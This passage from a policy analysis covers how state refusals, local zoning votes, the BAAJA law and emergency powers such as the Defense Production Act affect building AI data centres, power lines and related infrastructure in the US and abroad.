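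Grain Belt Express is a better example of what states can do. The developers planned a line of about 800 miles to carry wind power from Kansas through Missouri and Illinois to the Indiana border. The route crosses mostly private farmland, so the states made the decisions that mattered.

| Date | State | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 | Kansas and Indiana | Approved |
| July 2015 | Missouri | Refused, because the state would gain too little |
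| November 2015 | Illinois | Approved |
| August 2017 | Missouri | Refused, because the counties had not all consented |
| March 2018 | Illinois | Appeals court cancelled the 2015 approval |
| March 2019 | Missouri | Approved, after the state's supreme court rejected the need for county consent |
| March 2023 | Illinois | Approved again, under a new state law |
| August 2024 | Illinois | Appeals court cancelled the second approval |

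The developers appealed the last ruling to the Illinois Supreme Court. In July 2025, 12 years after the first states had approved the route, the federal Energy Department withdrew a conditional loan guarantee of $4.9 billion, and construction had still not started. The developers had won Missouri's consent partly by offering its towns cheap power from the line, a deal that took years to negotiate.

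### BAAJA's wider federal power over routes

Congress had tried to let FERC overrule states before. In 2005 it created a "backstop" that let FERC approve a power line in a federally designated corridor if a state withheld approval for more than a year. In 2009 an appeals court held that a state that refused a line had not "withheld" approval, so FERC could step in only when a state failed to decide. In 2011 another court threw out the study behind the corridors, which left none in effect, according to the Congressional Research Service (2011).

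Congress fixed the first problem in 2021. As the law firm Perkins Coie explains, FERC could now act if a state denied a line, failed to decide within a year or attached conditions that made the line uneconomic. Before FERC could grant eminent domain, the developer had to show that it had tried in good faith to deal with landowners early on. But the power still applied only inside a designated corridor, and FERC never used it.

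BAAJA lets FERC approve routes for interstate lines outside the corridors too, according to Orrick's *The President Signs Law to Speed Transmission Development* (2026). The law also requires grid operators to plan new lines, including lines between regions, at least every two years. Some opponents of the bill, such as the Natural Resources Defense Council, supported its transmission section.

Gas pipelines still have the stronger federal backstop, according to Heatmap News' *What the Permitting Bill Says About Data Centers* (2026). A power line developer can go to FERC only as a fallback, and FERC must study a route's environmental effects before approving it. If the new rules had applied to Grain Belt Express, its developers could probably have turned to FERC after Missouri first refused the line in July 2015. With a two-year FERC review, they might have had a permit by late 2017, before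 any court challenge.

FERC must also write many of the rules that put the law into practice. Camacho and Tamborrino (2026), in *Congress notched the permitting reform win*, call this an arduous task that puts the agency at the centre of several fights, including how to connect data centres without raising household bills. States that lose may go to court, and a dispute in Pennsylvania shows what they might argue. In 2021 the state refused a line that PJM had planned to relieve congestion, partly because it would raise prices for some Pennsylvanians. A federal judge overturned the refusal in 2023. According to Mondaq's *FERC Chairman Chides PJM Over Preemption Dispute on Regional Transmission Project*, the case raises critical questions about state and federal authority over building lines.

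### Who pays for a line

Approval is only part of the problem. The Congressional Research Service (2026) notes that much of what Congress discusses as "permitting" for power lines concerns other issues, such as planning and how to divide the costs. In Latitude Media's *Why fast-tracking transmission is permitting reform's biggest hurdle*, David Pomerantz, who runs a group that monitors utilities, says that states and utilities all fight to pay less and that these debates are where "a lot of transmission goes to die". He adds that utilities may oppose a long line because it would bring in power that undercuts their own plants.

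Suppose a $3 billion line is worth $2.5 billion to the state that receives the power, $1.5 billion to the state that sells it and nothing to the state in between. The line is worth building because its benefits total $4 billion. If the three states split the cost equally, the middle state refuses because it would pay $1 billion and get nothing. If they pay in proportion to their benefits, the receiving state pays about $1.9 billion, the selling state pays about $1.1 billion and the middle state pays nothing. The other two states still gain more than they pay. The middle state no longer loses money, though the towers still affect its residents' views.

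Regulators already try to match each state's share of the costs to its benefits, but no one can measure the benefits exactly, so each state argues that its own are small. BAAJA sets a federal framework for dividing the costs (Lala 2026, *The bipartisan permitting bill gets transmission right*). Representative Josh Harder, a California Democrat, called cost-sharing "by far probably the most important part of this bill" in an interview (DiGangi 2026, *BAAJA gives federal regulators 'bigger hammer' to break transmission blocks*). He may be right about lines between regions, because a federal permit is of little use to a developer if no one will pay for the line.

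Under separate rules for data centres, developers must pay upfront for the grid upgrades they need, so that other customers don't have to pay if a project fails. They must also report their energy use to the federal government. States and utilities may set stricter terms, and can auction spare grid capacity to data centres instead of allocating it first come, first served, as before. Many states had already begun to act. LexBlog counts more than 300 data centre bills across more than 30 states in 2026, and Oregon has required large users to sign long-term power contracts since 2025.

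The federal rules could double a data centre's energy costs and raise total project costs by 10%, according to a Rhodium Group analysis cited by Heatmap News. Developers in a hurry may accept these costs if BAAJA gets them a grid connection sooner, since they have paid heavily for on-site gas plants to avoid the wait. The rules might also reduce local anger over electricity bills, giving towns one less reason to refuse data centres.

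### Towns, zoning and lawsuits

A town's main power is zoning, the rules on what people may build where. If the zoning already allows data centres on a site, the developer needs only routine permits. Otherwise the developer needs a special permit or a rezoning, which usually requires public hearings and a vote by elected officials. Courts usually defer to a refusal, and in many states residents can force a referendum on an approved rezoning.

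A town can also impose a moratorium while it rewrites its rules. In 2002 the Supreme Court held that a 32-month ban on building around Lake Tahoe did not automatically entitle landowners to compensation. A town can therefore often stop construction for a year or two without paying anyone.

After a town approves a project, opponents can still sue. They may challenge the procedure. In August 2025, a judge voided the rezoning for a huge data centre campus in Prince William County, Virginia, because the county had not given proper public notice. Arnold & Porter find that opponents increasingly challenge environmental reviews done under state "little NEPA" laws. In a Georgia dispute over muddy runoff from more than 350 acres of cleared land, opponents combined claims under federal water law with state claims of nuisance and trespass.

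State law has mattered more since the Supreme Court narrowed the Clean Water Act in 2023. Willson (2026) reports in *The 'time-consuming' permits dozens of data centers are skipping* that the ruling has let new data centres speed through federal permitting. In the earlier example of a road through three acres of wetland, the company might now need no federal permit, and its opponents would then have to rely on state law or zoning.

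Congress could limit these suits, but an attempt this year failed. Earthjustice's *How We Rallied a Big Coalition* describes a House bill that the group believed would curb civil suits over data centre pollution. Earthjustice got more than 100 organisations to oppose it within 24 hours, and the House shelved it the next day.

### Does BAAJA override local zoning?

BAAJA does not override local zoning for data centres or stop states and towns from imposing moratoria. It offers local authorities technical help in assessing projects. Liu and colleagues conclude that the law will speed up the power lines data centres need but do little to stop local opposition. "We still have the power to block many destructive projects," says Mariel Nanasi, whose group is fighting an Oracle data centre in New Mexico.

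Congress could go further. In 1996 it barred towns from refusing mobile phone masts over radio emissions that meet federal standards, and required them to decide on applications within a reasonable time. States have even more power over towns, because towns get their zoning authority from the state. Michigan passed a law in 2023 that lets state regulators approve large wind and solar farms when local rules are too restrictive. A state could do the same for data centres or robot factories.

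For now, politicians are mostly moving the other way. The share of Americans who would oppose a data centre near their home rose from 42% to 71% in a year, according to Heatmap News polling. A Pew Research Center survey in September found that about three in five wouldn't want one in their community.

### The votes of 3 November 2026

CNBC counted 41 local measures on data centres in 10 states on 3 November, ranging from temporary pauses to outright bans. Voters sided against the industry in nearly all of them, and the news site Capital B reports that the one exception was Harwood, North Dakota. Liu and colleagues count more than 40 measures that passed, including at least 17 total bans, and report that several places will hold special elections on similar restrictions through early 2027.

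Local votes cover only small areas, but a statewide moratorium could close off a whole power market. Legislators in New York, Georgia and other states proposed such moratoriums in early 2026. Newly elected Democratic governors in at least nine states campaigned on pausing or restricting development, for instance by requiring renewable energy. A governor usually can't impose a formal ban without the legislature, but state agencies can slow projects through their own permits.

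Developers have started to offer more in return for consent. Jacob Hochard, an economist at the University of Wyoming, expects them to make concessions, such as paving roads or paying for a school, to avoid what he calls an "effective social veto". If this works, higher costs will replace many refusals, and a rich company can bear those costs more easily than a delay.

### How often does a refusal stop capacity?

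Data Center Watch, a tracker run by the firm 10a Labs, counted at least 106 data centres, worth about $198 billion, that developers dropped or delayed amid local opposition in the first half of 2026. The Heatmap Pro database counts more than 100 projects, worth over $260 billion, that developers cancelled after significant local pushback between January and late November. The two counts can't be added together because only the first includes delays. Both include projects that might have failed for other reasons.

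More than 2,800 data centres are in development across the country, according to Heatmap News. On those figures, developers cancelled about 3.5% of planned projects this year after local opposition. If they built all the cancelled capacity elsewhere 18 months later, the average delay across the industry would be less than three weeks. Cancelled projects may be larger than average, but even if they were twice the usual size, the average delay would be about five weeks.

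No tracker records whether cancelled projects are later built at another site or as part of a larger campus elsewhere. Probably at least three-quarters of the refused capacity eventually gets built elsewhere, because customers still want the computing power and most data centres can move. That estimate assumes that enough towns still say yes, which becomes less likely as refusals spread. If a developer tried one randomly chosen town after another and lost nine months on each failed attempt, its expected delay would grow as more towns refused.

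| Share of towns that refuse | Average failed attempts before a success | Average time lost |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.1 | 1 month |
| 50% | 1 | 9 months |
| 80% | 4 | 3 years |
| 90% | 9 | Nearly 7 years |

Raising the refusal rate from 10% to 50% adds eight months, while raising it from 80% to 90% adds almost four years. Developers can shorten the wait by applying in several places at once. With five applications and an 80% refusal rate, the chance that at least one town accepts is about two-thirds. Developers can also look for towns more likely to approve, or for federal land, where local zoning has much less force. But if several large states imposed moratoria together, the remaining sites would have to share the available grid capacity, and the wait for power there would grow.

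Ben Schifman of the Institute for Progress told Spotlight PA (2026) that local zoning, state and municipal permits, grid connection and supply chains all tend to constrain data centres more than federal permitting does. The wait for a grid connection can reach six or seven years, so joining a new queue in another town may delay a project longer than the zoning fight did.

Refusals do more damage to power line projects than to sites. Massachusetts wanted hydroelectric power from Quebec and first chose a line through New Hampshire, which refused it in February 2018. The state then switched to a route through Maine, the New England Clean Energy Connect, one of the contested lines that Ferrey (2025) examines. Maine voters rejected that line in November 2021, after construction had begun. Work stopped until a jury found in April 2023 that the developers had built enough to earn a legal right to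 finish. The line began delivering power in January 2026, nearly eight years after New Hampshire's refusal.

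## Which emergency powers can a government use without a war?

BAAJA leaves towns and states free to refuse many projects, so a president who wants to build quickly may turn to emergency law. Without a war, the US government can have factories fill chosen orders first, pay companies to expand, keep old power stations running and shorten environmental studies. It generally cannot fix prices or seize factories, and it takes land mostly under ordinary law. Judges disagree about whether it can override a state that refuses a project.

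### What a declaration unlocks

Under the National Emergencies Act of 1976, a president who declares a national emergency can use only the emergency powers that Congress has already written into particular statutes, and must name the statutes the government will use. The Brennan Center for Justice, a legal research group, has counted well over 100 of these statutes, most of them narrow. One lets the Pentagon start military building projects that Congress has not approved, which is how Trump paid for part of the Mexican border wall in 2019. Another, from 1958, lets agencies amend contracts without following the usual rules, as a clause of the First War Powers Act had done.

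An emergency lasts a year, but the president can renew it indefinitely. Congress can vote to end it, but the president can veto the resolution, so in practice Congress needs a two-thirds vote in both houses. In February 2025 the Senate voted 52 to 47 against ending Trump's energy emergency.

### Priority orders and public finance

The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president prioritise contracts, allocate materials and finance production for national defence, which the Act defines to include energy production. It doesn't depend on a declaration of war or emergency. Congress modelled it on the War Powers Acts of 1941 and 1942, but the president can use it "whether or not an 'emergency' situation exists", according to the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel in *Preemptive Effect of Defense Production Act Order on State Law* (2026).

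Title I of the Act works much like the wartime priority ratings did, since a company must fill rated orders first. The maximum penalty has not changed since 1942, so inflation has cut the value of the $10,000 fine by about 95%. Officials now have only two ratings to give, and the Pentagon keeps the higher one for a few weapons programmes.

A priority rating moves an order up the queue without increasing the factory's output. Suppose a factory builds 50 large transformers a year and has orders for 125, so a new customer waits two and a half years. If the government rates an order for ten more, those ten ship in about ten weeks and every other customer waits ten weeks longer. That could rescue one important data centre, but it would do little for a buildout in which thousands of sites need transformers. If officials rated all of those orders, the ratings would become meaningless, as they did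 in 1941.

Title III of the Defense Production Act funds new capacity through loans, loan guarantees, purchases and promises to buy, so it is the closest modern equivalent of the Defense Plant Corporation. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026), grants and purchases above $50 million for a single shortage normally need an act of Congress. The president can waive that rule to avert a shortage that would severely harm national defence.

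### Power plants and foreign trade

Section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act of 1935 lets the energy secretary order companies to generate or deliver electricity during a war or a power shortage, without a presidential declaration. If a company breaks an environmental law because it is obeying such an order, that does not count as a violation, but an order that conflicts with environmental law lasts at most 90 days unless the secretary renews it.

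Energy Secretary Chris Wright used section 202(c) in May 2025 to stop Consumers Energy from closing the J.H. Campbell coal plant in Michigan eight days before it was due to shut, and he has renewed the order repeatedly. The company said complying had cost it a net $80 million by the end of September. Wright issued similar orders for plants in several other states, and during a winter storm in January 2026 he let grid operators call on backup generators at data centres. The section covers only temporary connections and existing equipment, so it cannot give a new factory a permanent power line, but keeping a coal plant open leaves more electricity for new customers.

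The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 requires the president to declare a national emergency over a threat that comes largely from abroad. The president can then freeze foreign property and block transactions with foreigners. Those powers could stop a builder from buying from a Chinese supplier, but they cannot make an American factory produce anything or excuse a builder from a permit. Trump used the Act in 2025 to put tariffs on most imports. On 20 February 2026 the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that the Act does not authorise tariffs. Tariffs on steel, which builders also pay, stayed in place because they rest on a separate 1962 trade law.

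### Emergency environmental reviews

NEPA has no emergency exemption, but agencies have long used shortened procedures after events such as hurricanes. The energy emergency extended these procedures to ordinary projects. The Interior Department relied on that extension to set limits of 14 and 28 days for environmental studies, and it also shortened its consultations on endangered species and historic sites.

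The Army Corps of Engineers has its own emergency procedure for wetland permits. In April 2025 it applied the procedure to a tunnel for Enbridge's Line 5 oil pipeline under the Great Lakes, aiming to decide that autumn, but later postponed the decision to 2026. Fifteen states sued in May 2025, arguing that there was no real emergency. Their argument has some merit, because the Corps' rules refer to dangers to life and property and to "unforeseen" economic hardship, while the growth in electricity demand is gradual and widely forecast.

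Rushing an environmental study can also hurt an agency in court. In March 2026 a judge ordered the administration to hand over correspondence about the restart of an oil field off California. The judge had found evidence that agencies rushed the environmental studies in "bad faith", according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Administration Must Produce Sable Pipeline Correspondence*, and cited a "compressed directive" to finish one assessment. Agencies now risk less by rushing, because BAAJA limits what courts can do about a bad NEPA study.

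### The energy emergency and its money

Trump declared an energy emergency on 20 January 2025. He blamed state and local policies for energy shortages, which he said were worst in the Northeast and on the West Coast. In March 2025 he invoked Title III of the Defense Production Act for minerals. That July, the Pentagon used the Act to buy $400 million of stock in MP Materials, which mines rare earths used in motors for weapons and robots. The same month, Congress set aside $1 billion for the Act, available until 30 September 2027.

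The next steps came in 2026, during the war with Iran. In March Trump gave the Energy Department direct authority to allocate contracts for energy under Title I, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Trump's DPA Play*. On 20 April he signed five determinations that opened Title III to coal, petroleum, natural gas, grid equipment and "large-scale energy and energy-related infrastructure". The White House's *Presidential Determination Pursuant to Section 303 of the Defense Production Act* (2026), the one on grid equipment, covers transformers and the special steel inside them, power lines and circuit breakers. It finds that industry cannot supply them in time without federal help.

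All five determinations waived the limits on Title III spending but provided no new money, as Akin Gump's *New Defense Production Act Presidential Determinations Authorize Department of Energy Action* (2026) points out. President Biden issued a similar determination on transformers in June 2022, but buyers still faced long waits in 2025. The Federation of American Scientists calls the large-scale infrastructure determination a catch-all, and infers from its reference to "intermittent" supply that wind and solar will probably not qualify.

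In June Trump used the Defense Production Act to boost weapon supplies after the war had depleted interceptor missile stocks, according to The National's *Trump uses Cold War-era law to boost US weapon supplies* (2026). In September he let the Interior Department use the Act's energy powers independently of the Energy Department (*Trump shifts Defense Production Act energy authority to Interior and Energy departments* (2026)). The awards below come from Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026) and the Department of Energy's *Energy Department to Use Defense Production Act Funding to Restart American Refinery* (2026).

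| Announced in 2026 | Purpose | Up to ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| June | Upgrades to 13 coal-fired power plants | 425 |
| June | Coal export terminal in Oakland, California | 75 |
| October | Transmission upgrades in Virginia and West Virginia | 50 |
| 19 October | Constitution gas pipeline, Pennsylvania to New York | 42 |
| 22 October | Oil refineries | 150 |
| | Total | 742 |

If all of these awards came from the $1 billion, they would use nearly three-quarters of the money, with about 7% going to the grid. None of them pays for a transformer factory. The transmission project should add about 290 megawatts of capacity in two years, roughly what one large data centre uses. Money can do little for the pipeline, because New York denied it a water-quality certificate in 2016 and a federal grant does not replace that certificate.

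On the day of the refinery announcement, Trump also signed a determination that petroleum production and refining are essential to national defence (Reuters' *Trump invokes Cold War-era Defense Production Act for oil production, refining* (2026)). It directs the secretary of war, the administration's current title for the defence secretary, to act, whereas the April determination on petroleum directed the energy secretary. It names no projects and sets no spending total (EconoTimes' *Trump Directs Secretary of War to Support U.S. Petroleum Capacity* (2026)).

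### Restarting a pipeline that California had closed

The broadest use of the Act so far involved an order rather than a grant. In 2015 an onshore pipeline near Santa Barbara burst and spilled about 2,500 barrels of oil. Sable Offshore later bought the pipeline and the offshore field it served, and began trying to restart them in 2024. California regulators refused to let the pipeline run.

On 13 March 2026 Wright ordered Sable to resume pumping at once, and oil was flowing within days. The administration cited the conflict with Iran, according to Pipeline Journal's *Judge Blocks Trump-Backed Restart of Santa Barbara Pipeline*. Ten days earlier, the Office of Legal Counsel had set out the legal argument. It reasoned that a presidential order based on a statute has the force of federal law, which prevails over conflicting state law. The Act lets the president "allocate" services, which it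 defines to include any effort needed for production. The office concluded that the president can compel a company to produce and tell it to disregard state laws that would interfere.

Two judges have reached different conclusions. On 17 April Donna Geck, a state judge, refused to lift an injunction against the restart (Baustin, 2026, *California judge restricts offshore oil company despite Trump administration intervention*). According to the Santa Barbara News-Press, Geck relied largely on a precedent about chemical companies that the government had compelled under the Act to supply Agent Orange, the herbicide used in Vietnam. On 19 August Stephen Wilson, a federal judge, ruled that Wright's order overrides any state law that conflicts with Sable's ability to run the pipeline, but he still made Sable pay $1.5 million for breaking an earlier court settlement (Oil & Gas Journal, *Federal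 judge allows Sable Offshore to continue California pipeline operations*). According to Law360's *Feds Gain Ground In Energy Permit Turf War With States*, Wilson's ruling will probably encourage the government to override other states but will not settle the question.

The order saved time, since Sable had failed for about two years to get the state's permission. Its effect on oil production is less clear. The Justice Department puts the flow at about 30,000 barrels a day, while Oil & Gas Journal estimated August output at about 6,000. The California Governor's Office (2026) objected in April that petrol still cost over $1 a gallon more, a month after the restart. Petrol prices are a poor test of the order, because the war was disrupting world supplies and even the promised 50,000 barrels a day is about 0.25% of what Americans use.

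### Does the Defense Production Act waive environmental or land law?

The Defense Production Act does not exempt projects from NEPA, the Clean Water Act or other federal environmental laws. Sable needed a separate federal permit to excuse its pipeline from certain safety rules. California sued over that permit in July (Gillies, *Attorney General Challenges Legality of Trump Administration's Special Permit for Sable Offshore*, 2026), and environmental groups did so in September (Pacific Coast Business Times, *Environmental groups sue Trump administration over Sable's restart of oil production*, 2026).

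The Act protects companies from "damages or penalties" for anything they do to comply with an order, even if a court later finds the order invalid. This gives companies a strong incentive to obey. But the provision does not mention injunctions, so it may not stop a judge from ordering a company to halt work.

The Act gives no power to take land. The 1950 version allowed the president to requisition property, but Congress let that power lapse in 1953. California argues that Wright's order directs Sable to violate the state's property rights, according to Bloomberg Law's *California Seeks to Block Energy Department Sable Restart Order* (2026). Part of the pipeline runs through a state park, and the state had not granted the company a long-term right to keep it there. A president who wanted a new factory on a farm would have a harder case, because nothing would already be built there.

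It is unsettled whether the Defense Production Act can override state environmental and zoning laws. According to Beveridge & Diamond's *New DOJ OLC Opinion Authorizes Broad Use of the Defense Production Act* (2026), the government's reasoning could extend well beyond one pipeline, including to decisions about where energy projects are built. The Act's definition of services also covers "the construction of facilities". If higher courts accepted the government's reading, a president could try ordering a company to build a data centre's power plant, or perhaps the data centre itself, on land where the town had refused it. No court has ruled on such an order. Even then, lenders might not want to finance the building, because the next president could withdraw the order.

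### What the courts and Congress can stop

The main limit on presidential seizures is a Supreme Court ruling from the Korean War. On 8 April 1952, hours before a planned national steel strike, President Truman ordered the commerce secretary to take over most of the country's steel mills. The Court ruled six to three on 2 June that Truman had no such power. No statute authorised the seizure, and Congress had rejected a power of this kind when it wrote the Taft–Hartley Act. The workers then struck for 53 days. Roosevelt's 1941 seizure of North American Aviation, which also cited only the president's general powers, would probably fail under this ruling. A 1948 conscription law still lets the president take over a plant that refuses an order for the armed forces.

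Justice Robert Jackson wrote in the steel case that a president's power is greatest when Congress has authorised the action. The Office of Legal Counsel says the pipeline order falls in that category. The steel and tariff rulings both depended on whether Congress had granted the power, so the Sable dispute may depend on how much the word "allocate" covers. The office also argues that courts probably cannot review a finding that an order is necessary for national defence. If so, the main remaining check would be the meaning of the statute's words.

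Congress also limits the Act by renewing it for short periods. Most of it lapsed on 30 September 2025. Congress revived it in November, then extended it in December to September 2026 (Congressional Research Service, *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act*, 2026). A stopgap funding law, which Trump signed on 2 September, moved the date to 11 December 2026 (Senate Appropriations Committee draft, 2026). If Congress lets the Act lapse again, the protection from liability will survive, but the government won't be able to offer new Title III finance. A transformer maker deciding whether to build a plant that will run for decades cannot rely much on a programme that Congress renews for months at a time.

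A House committee voted 41 to 0 in April to extend the Act to 2031. The bill would limit the president's use of Title I priorities to dealing with a declared emergency, natural disaster or public health emergency. That limit might not restrain a president much, because Trump has already declared an energy emergency.

### Arguments for and against

Grabow (2026), in *The Defense Production Act*, published by the libertarian Cato Institute, argues that presidents of both parties have turned a wartime law into a general tool for subsidising favoured industries. Roll Call's account of the October awards gives this some support, since officials announced several of them alongside Republican candidates in competitive races. CBS News' *Trump to use the Defense Production Act to boost U.S. gas* (2026) reports that the administration says the awards will lower fuel prices, but that experts are sceptical.

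Others object to the choice of projects more than to the powers. Dodge and Tucker (2026), in *Trump Wields Defense Production Act to Promote Fossil Fuels*, want the government to use the Act for every energy source. The law professor Farber (2026), in *Would You Believe That, by Law, Renewables are a National Defense Priority?*, jokes that a truly socialist president should read the Act carefully. This is a real difficulty for the Act's current supporters, because if it is used to override California for an oil pipeline, a later president could cite that precedent to override Texas for a wind farm.

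Linda Krop of the Environmental Defense Center, one of the groups opposing Sable, says anyone who cares about state sovereignty should be outraged (KEYT (2026)). The Office of Legal Counsel argues that the Constitution gives national defence to the federal government alone, so states cannot obstruct it. This argument is strongest when the goods are scarce and the need is military. It is weaker for a commercial data centre, although a president could describe AI as a defence technology.

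The Act is easiest to justify for equipment supply. The Federation of American Scientists calls federal action on transformers and circuit breakers "absolutely crucial" because the United States relies heavily on imports. Public financing for manufacturing this equipment would add capacity without overriding anyone's refusal.

### How today's powers compare with those of 1942

| Power | 1942 and 1943 | Late 2026 |
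|---|---|---|
| Put chosen orders first | Yes | Yes, with the same maximum penalties |
| Ration scarce materials | Yes | Yes, but controlling the civilian market requires findings of scarcity and hardship |
| Fix prices and wages | Yes | No, unless Congress passes a resolution |
| Take over factories | Yes, including over strikes | Only if a plant refuses a military order |
| Take land | On filing a petition | On depositing the estimated price, if Congress has authorised and funded the project |
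| Override state law | In limited cases | Disputed between a federal and a state judge |
| Set aside federal environmental law | Little existed | For power plants, 90 days at a time |

The two sets of powers are most alike in how they handle priorities and differ most in funding. The $6.5 billion of military spending that Congress authorised in the summer of 1940 equalled about 6% of that year's national output. The $1 billion it set aside for the Defense Production Act in 2025 is about 0.003% of output today. The $30.4 billion that the Pentagon requested for 2027 would be about 0.1%. The comparison is rough, because the 1940 money also bought weapons.

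Large technology companies can pay for their own data centres, so the lack of public money matters less for them than for their suppliers. A transformer maker that doubles its capacity may be left with an idle plant if demand for AI falls, so it may hesitate to expand, as Alcoa hesitated to build smelters until the government took on most of the risk.

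## Can builders avoid the delays by using federal land, special zones or their own power plants?

A company that cannot get a rule waived can sometimes choose a site or a design that the rule does not cover. Since 2025 AI developers have tried federal land, zones that promise faster approval, sites abroad and gas turbines next to the data centre. Only the turbines have clearly saved time so far, and a court may yet make xAI pay for using them.

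### Federal land replaces a town vote with a federal study

States and towns cannot zone federal property without Congress's consent. A private company that leases the land has less protection. In 1987 the Supreme Court let California require an environmental permit from a mining company working in a national forest, while assuming that the state could not decide how the land was used. A data centre on federal land probably does not need local zoning approval, but it still needs state air and water permits.

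Because the agency can refuse a lease of federal land, NEPA requires it to study the environmental effects before signing. Many data centres on private land avoid that study. By the earlier estimates, the study adds five months to just over a year, so using federal land saves little time where about half of towns would refuse a project, but a lot where most would refuse.

BAAJA makes federal land more attractive, since a court can no longer cancel a lease solely because the NEPA study was poor, but it does not shorten the wait for power.

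### The executive orders of 2025

President Biden issued the first order on 14 January 2025, six days before leaving office. It directed the Defense and Energy Departments to lease sites where companies could build AI infrastructure "at speed and scale" (White House, *Statement by President Biden on the Executive Order on Advancing U.S. Leadership*, 2025). Biden also wanted the sites to speed up the growth of clean energy and to be fully operating by the end of 2027.

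Trump revoked that order on 23 July 2025 and issued another, which the Federal Register published as *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (2025). It covers data centres that need more than 100 megawatts of new power for AI, and also the factories, power plants and transmission lines that supply them. Projects qualify if, for example, the sponsor commits at least $500 million. The order dropped Biden's clean-energy aims and made several changes to reviews:

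- Agencies must look for existing NEPA exclusions that fit these projects and write new ones.
- Officials presume that a project needs no NEPA review merely because it receives federal money, if that money covers less than half its cost.
- Wildlife agencies study common construction work for the next ten years in one consultation, so that each site does not need its own study of the same activities.
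- The Energy and Interior Departments offer sites on their land, and the Pentagon leases land on its bases by competition.

A president cannot repeal a statute by executive order, so agencies still have to justify each exclusion under NEPA. The order mainly makes officials work on these projects first.

### What has happened at the sites

The Energy Department owns large sites left over from the nuclear weapons programme, some with transmission lines and water supplies that a new campus could use. By late 2026 it had made the most progress at two former uranium-enrichment plants.

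| Site | Progress by late summer 2026 | Planned power |
|---|---|---|
| Portsmouth, Ohio | Partnership announced, lease not yet final | – |
| Paducah, Kentucky | Developers named in July, lease not yet final | 1.8 GW campus, 2 GW of new gas plants |
| Savannah River, South Carolina | Lease talks began in July | 2 GW on site |
| Oak Ridge, Tennessee | Department turned down all proposals | – |

At Paducah, the US Department of Energy asked for offers in November 2025 and named the developers, Brookfield and NextEra Energy, eight months later. Private investors are to spend more than $100 billion, and the department expects construction to finish in 2031, according to its *Energy Department Announces Partnership to Expand Reliable, Affordable Energy Access* (2026). Parts of the campus may open earlier, but 2031 is more than three years after Biden's target. Kentucky's state utility regulator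 must also still approve the power agreement. At Savannah River, the government has chosen the contractor Amentum to negotiate a lease in phases, according to World Nuclear News' *Amentum selected for Savannah River AI project* (2026).

In 1942 the Army gained possession of the land at Oak Ridge about a week after ordering its purchase. When the Energy Department requested proposals for two parcels there on 27 October 2025, the government already owned the land. The department received some proposals before its 1 December deadline, but by August 2026 it was turning them down so that it could finish the leases in Ohio and Kentucky, as Pounds reported in *DOE dialing back data-center investment in Oak Ridge -- for now*. The only reason a spokesman gave was where the department wanted to put its resources, and he did not rule out data centres at Oak Ridge later. Local law does not explain the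 decision, because the two-year moratoriums that both surrounding counties were adopting did not apply inside the city of Oak Ridge.

A private data centre on a military base could also interfere with the base's work. Trump's order makes base leases "subject to security and force protection considerations". In October 2025 the Air Force invited proposals for about 3,100 acres on five bases. In June 2026 House appropriators added language to the defence spending bill requiring scrutiny of proposed data centres on military installations, then approved the bill by 34 votes to 27 (Picon, 2026, *Appropriators weigh in on data centers, minerals loan*). Developers who chose a base to escape local politics may face the same complaints from members of Congress.

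### Special zones in the United States

OpenAI has proposed "AI Economic Zones", where states and the federal government would agree to speed up permits for data centres and power plants. Goetzel, writing for Harvard's Kennedy School, sees the idea as a chance for governors and universities to build a wider local industry around a data centre. The Institute for Progress has proposed "special compute zones", where the government would help with permits and power in return for stronger security at AI companies.

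No American zone can waive all the relevant law by itself. A state can override its towns' zoning and shorten its own reviews, but it cannot waive the Clean Air Act. Congress could waive federal law, but so far it has not given developers zones like those in *AI 2027*. Most existing state zones offer lower taxes. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, argues in *Oppose State "Special Economic Zones"* that such zones rarely benefit residents and lack ways for them to hold companies to account. Its criticism is mainly about who gains from the zones, and it leaves open whether they speed up construction.

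### Britain's AI Growth Zones

Britain has gone further than the United States in creating zones, though planning law still applies in its AI growth zones. The government promised these zones faster planning decisions and better access to power, and named the first, Culham in Oxfordshire, in January 2025. By January 2026 it had designated five and reported £28.2 billion of prospective investment, according to Dods Political Intelligence's *Do AI Growth Zones Deliver Locally?*, which judged the results mixed.

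Culham was still only a proposal on 30 November 2026, nearly two years after its designation, according to Oxford Clarion's *Oxfordshire welcomes its new AI overlords* (2026). A freedom-of-information request by the property data firm Search Acumen found that South Oxfordshire, the surrounding district, had one relevant planning permission in 2025, down from five in 2024 (Data Centre Review's *AI Growth Zones yet to accelerate planning activity, FOI data suggests*). These figures rule out a rapid rise in approvals in 2025, but they are weak evidence that the policy has failed, because the numbers are small and a zone created in January could hardly have produced many permissions by December.

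The investment totals announced for zones can be misleading. The government announced the North East zone in September 2025 with up to £20 billion of investment, but officials later told the campaign group Spotlight on Corruption that this was an estimate of the extra investment needed to use the site's electricity supply. Ten large data centres in the region had already received planning permission that March, and developers planned no others. These findings come from Spotlight on Corruption's *Zoned Out*, as summarised by a blogger who advised on it (EuropeanPowell (2026), *Zoned by the Applicants*). The zone cannot have sped up planning decisions that councils had already made, although it might still help the data centres get power sooner.

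Power is the harder problem in Britain. The Guardian investigated an £8.2 billion Scottish project and accused it of misrepresenting its plans to bring a nuclear reactor's worth of electricity to a rural site (Prolific North, *£8.2bn Scottish datacentre development running out of steam?*, 2026). In Essex, the cloud company Nscale faces years of delay to what it had billed as the country's largest AI supercomputer because the grid cannot supply enough power, according to *Nvidia-backed Neocloud Nscale faces years of delay* (Cawley, 2026). Microsoft, the intended main tenant, has pulled out (DCD, *Microsoft pulls out of delayed Nscale data center in Loughton, Essex*). A quicker planning decision would not have solved either project's power problem.

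### Choosing another country's law

A developer can also build abroad. In May 2025 the United States and the United Arab Emirates announced a 5-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi, where OpenAI and its partners planned a 1-gigawatt data centre, Stargate UAE, with the first 200 megawatts due in 2026. The developer there deals mainly with one government, which has close ties to the landowners, the power supplier and the local AI company. It does not face town votes or a NEPA suit.

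Exporting advanced AI chips to the Emirates still requires a US licence. Approvals for the campus came months after the deal, and Washington could withhold later ones. The war with Iran in 2026 also made the risks to investors in the Gulf much clearer.

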